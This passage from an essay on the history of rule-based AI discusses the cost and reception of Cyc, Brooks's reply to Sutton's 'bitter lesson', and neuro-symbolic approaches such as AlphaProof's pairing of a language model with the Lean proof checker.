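The cost of experts, which many people blame for the decline of rules, can't be the whole explanation, because rules were still the most common method among text products in 2013. Companies that had bought expert systems did know this cost well, since half of XCON's rules were changing every year by 1987. The market for such systems shrank soon afterwards, which may have made researchers less willing to work on rules.

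Cyc is the largest test of how much work and money rule writing takes. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense in logic. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written statements. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, the project had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. These figures work out to less than $7 and about eight minutes of work per rule, which is surprisingly low given that staff checked every statement by hand.

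The Cyc project avoided much of the multiplication that makes flat rules so long. For example, the program had to be able to infer that a moose is not a mouse. Covering every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would have taken about a hundred million rules. The staff instead gave it the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. This works because the classification is almost exact, whereas no similarly tidy rule connects *dlrs* with interest rates.

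Speed was a harder problem. Cyc's logic could express what one country hopes another believes, but the general program for drawing conclusions from it was extremely slow. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached this program as a last resort and timed out. His team quietly turned it off around 2013, and Cyc instead answered questions with more than 1,100 specialised programs for tasks such as following chains of locations or balancing chemical equations.

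Cyc had little influence outside the company that owned it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he admired Cyc as an experiment but never managed to use it. Liu considers the project a failure that secrecy made worse. Cyc's history shows that people can write tens of millions of rules at a bearable cost, but it is much weaker evidence of how well such rules work, because outsiders could seldom test the system.

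### Human design inside learned systems

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learning moves the human work somewhere else. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard program for labelling images. Its designers build in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture by applying the same small set of weights at every position. A filter that looks at 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights, whatever the size of the image. A unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000 × 1,000 image has a million weights, and would have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

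So human knowledge can make a problem with a million variables manageable for a fitted model too. Brooks also mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red. He says that collecting enough images to teach a network about colour would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

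He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. He also thought that AI could not keep advancing this way, because only very large companies could afford the computing needed to train many of the networks. That prediction has not held so far. Such companies have trained far larger models since 2019, and those models have kept improving.

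The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks learning from data is necessary but not enough. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he writes that someone still has to do what Lenat attempted, though not necessarily with Cyc. Belle and Marcus favour neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic. They argue that neural networks need a lot of data, do badly when conditions change, and cannot guarantee that an answer obeys a constraint. They also call the reasoning of language models brittle, but they cite a 2022 study, and the models have become much better at reasoning since then.

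Their strongest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combines a language model with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The model suggests steps, and a search tries them out. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so it rejects steps that are plausible but false.

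AlphaProof uses a different method for each kind of problem. At each point in a proof there are a vast number of possible next steps, and choosing a promising one means weighing uncertain evidence, which the model has learned to do from examples. Checking a step is exact, so hand-written rules of logic do it perfectly, however long the proof. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if somebody has translated the original problem wrongly, it will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. Sorting news has no exact check like Lean's, because only an indexer's judgement can settle whether a story belongs under Interest.
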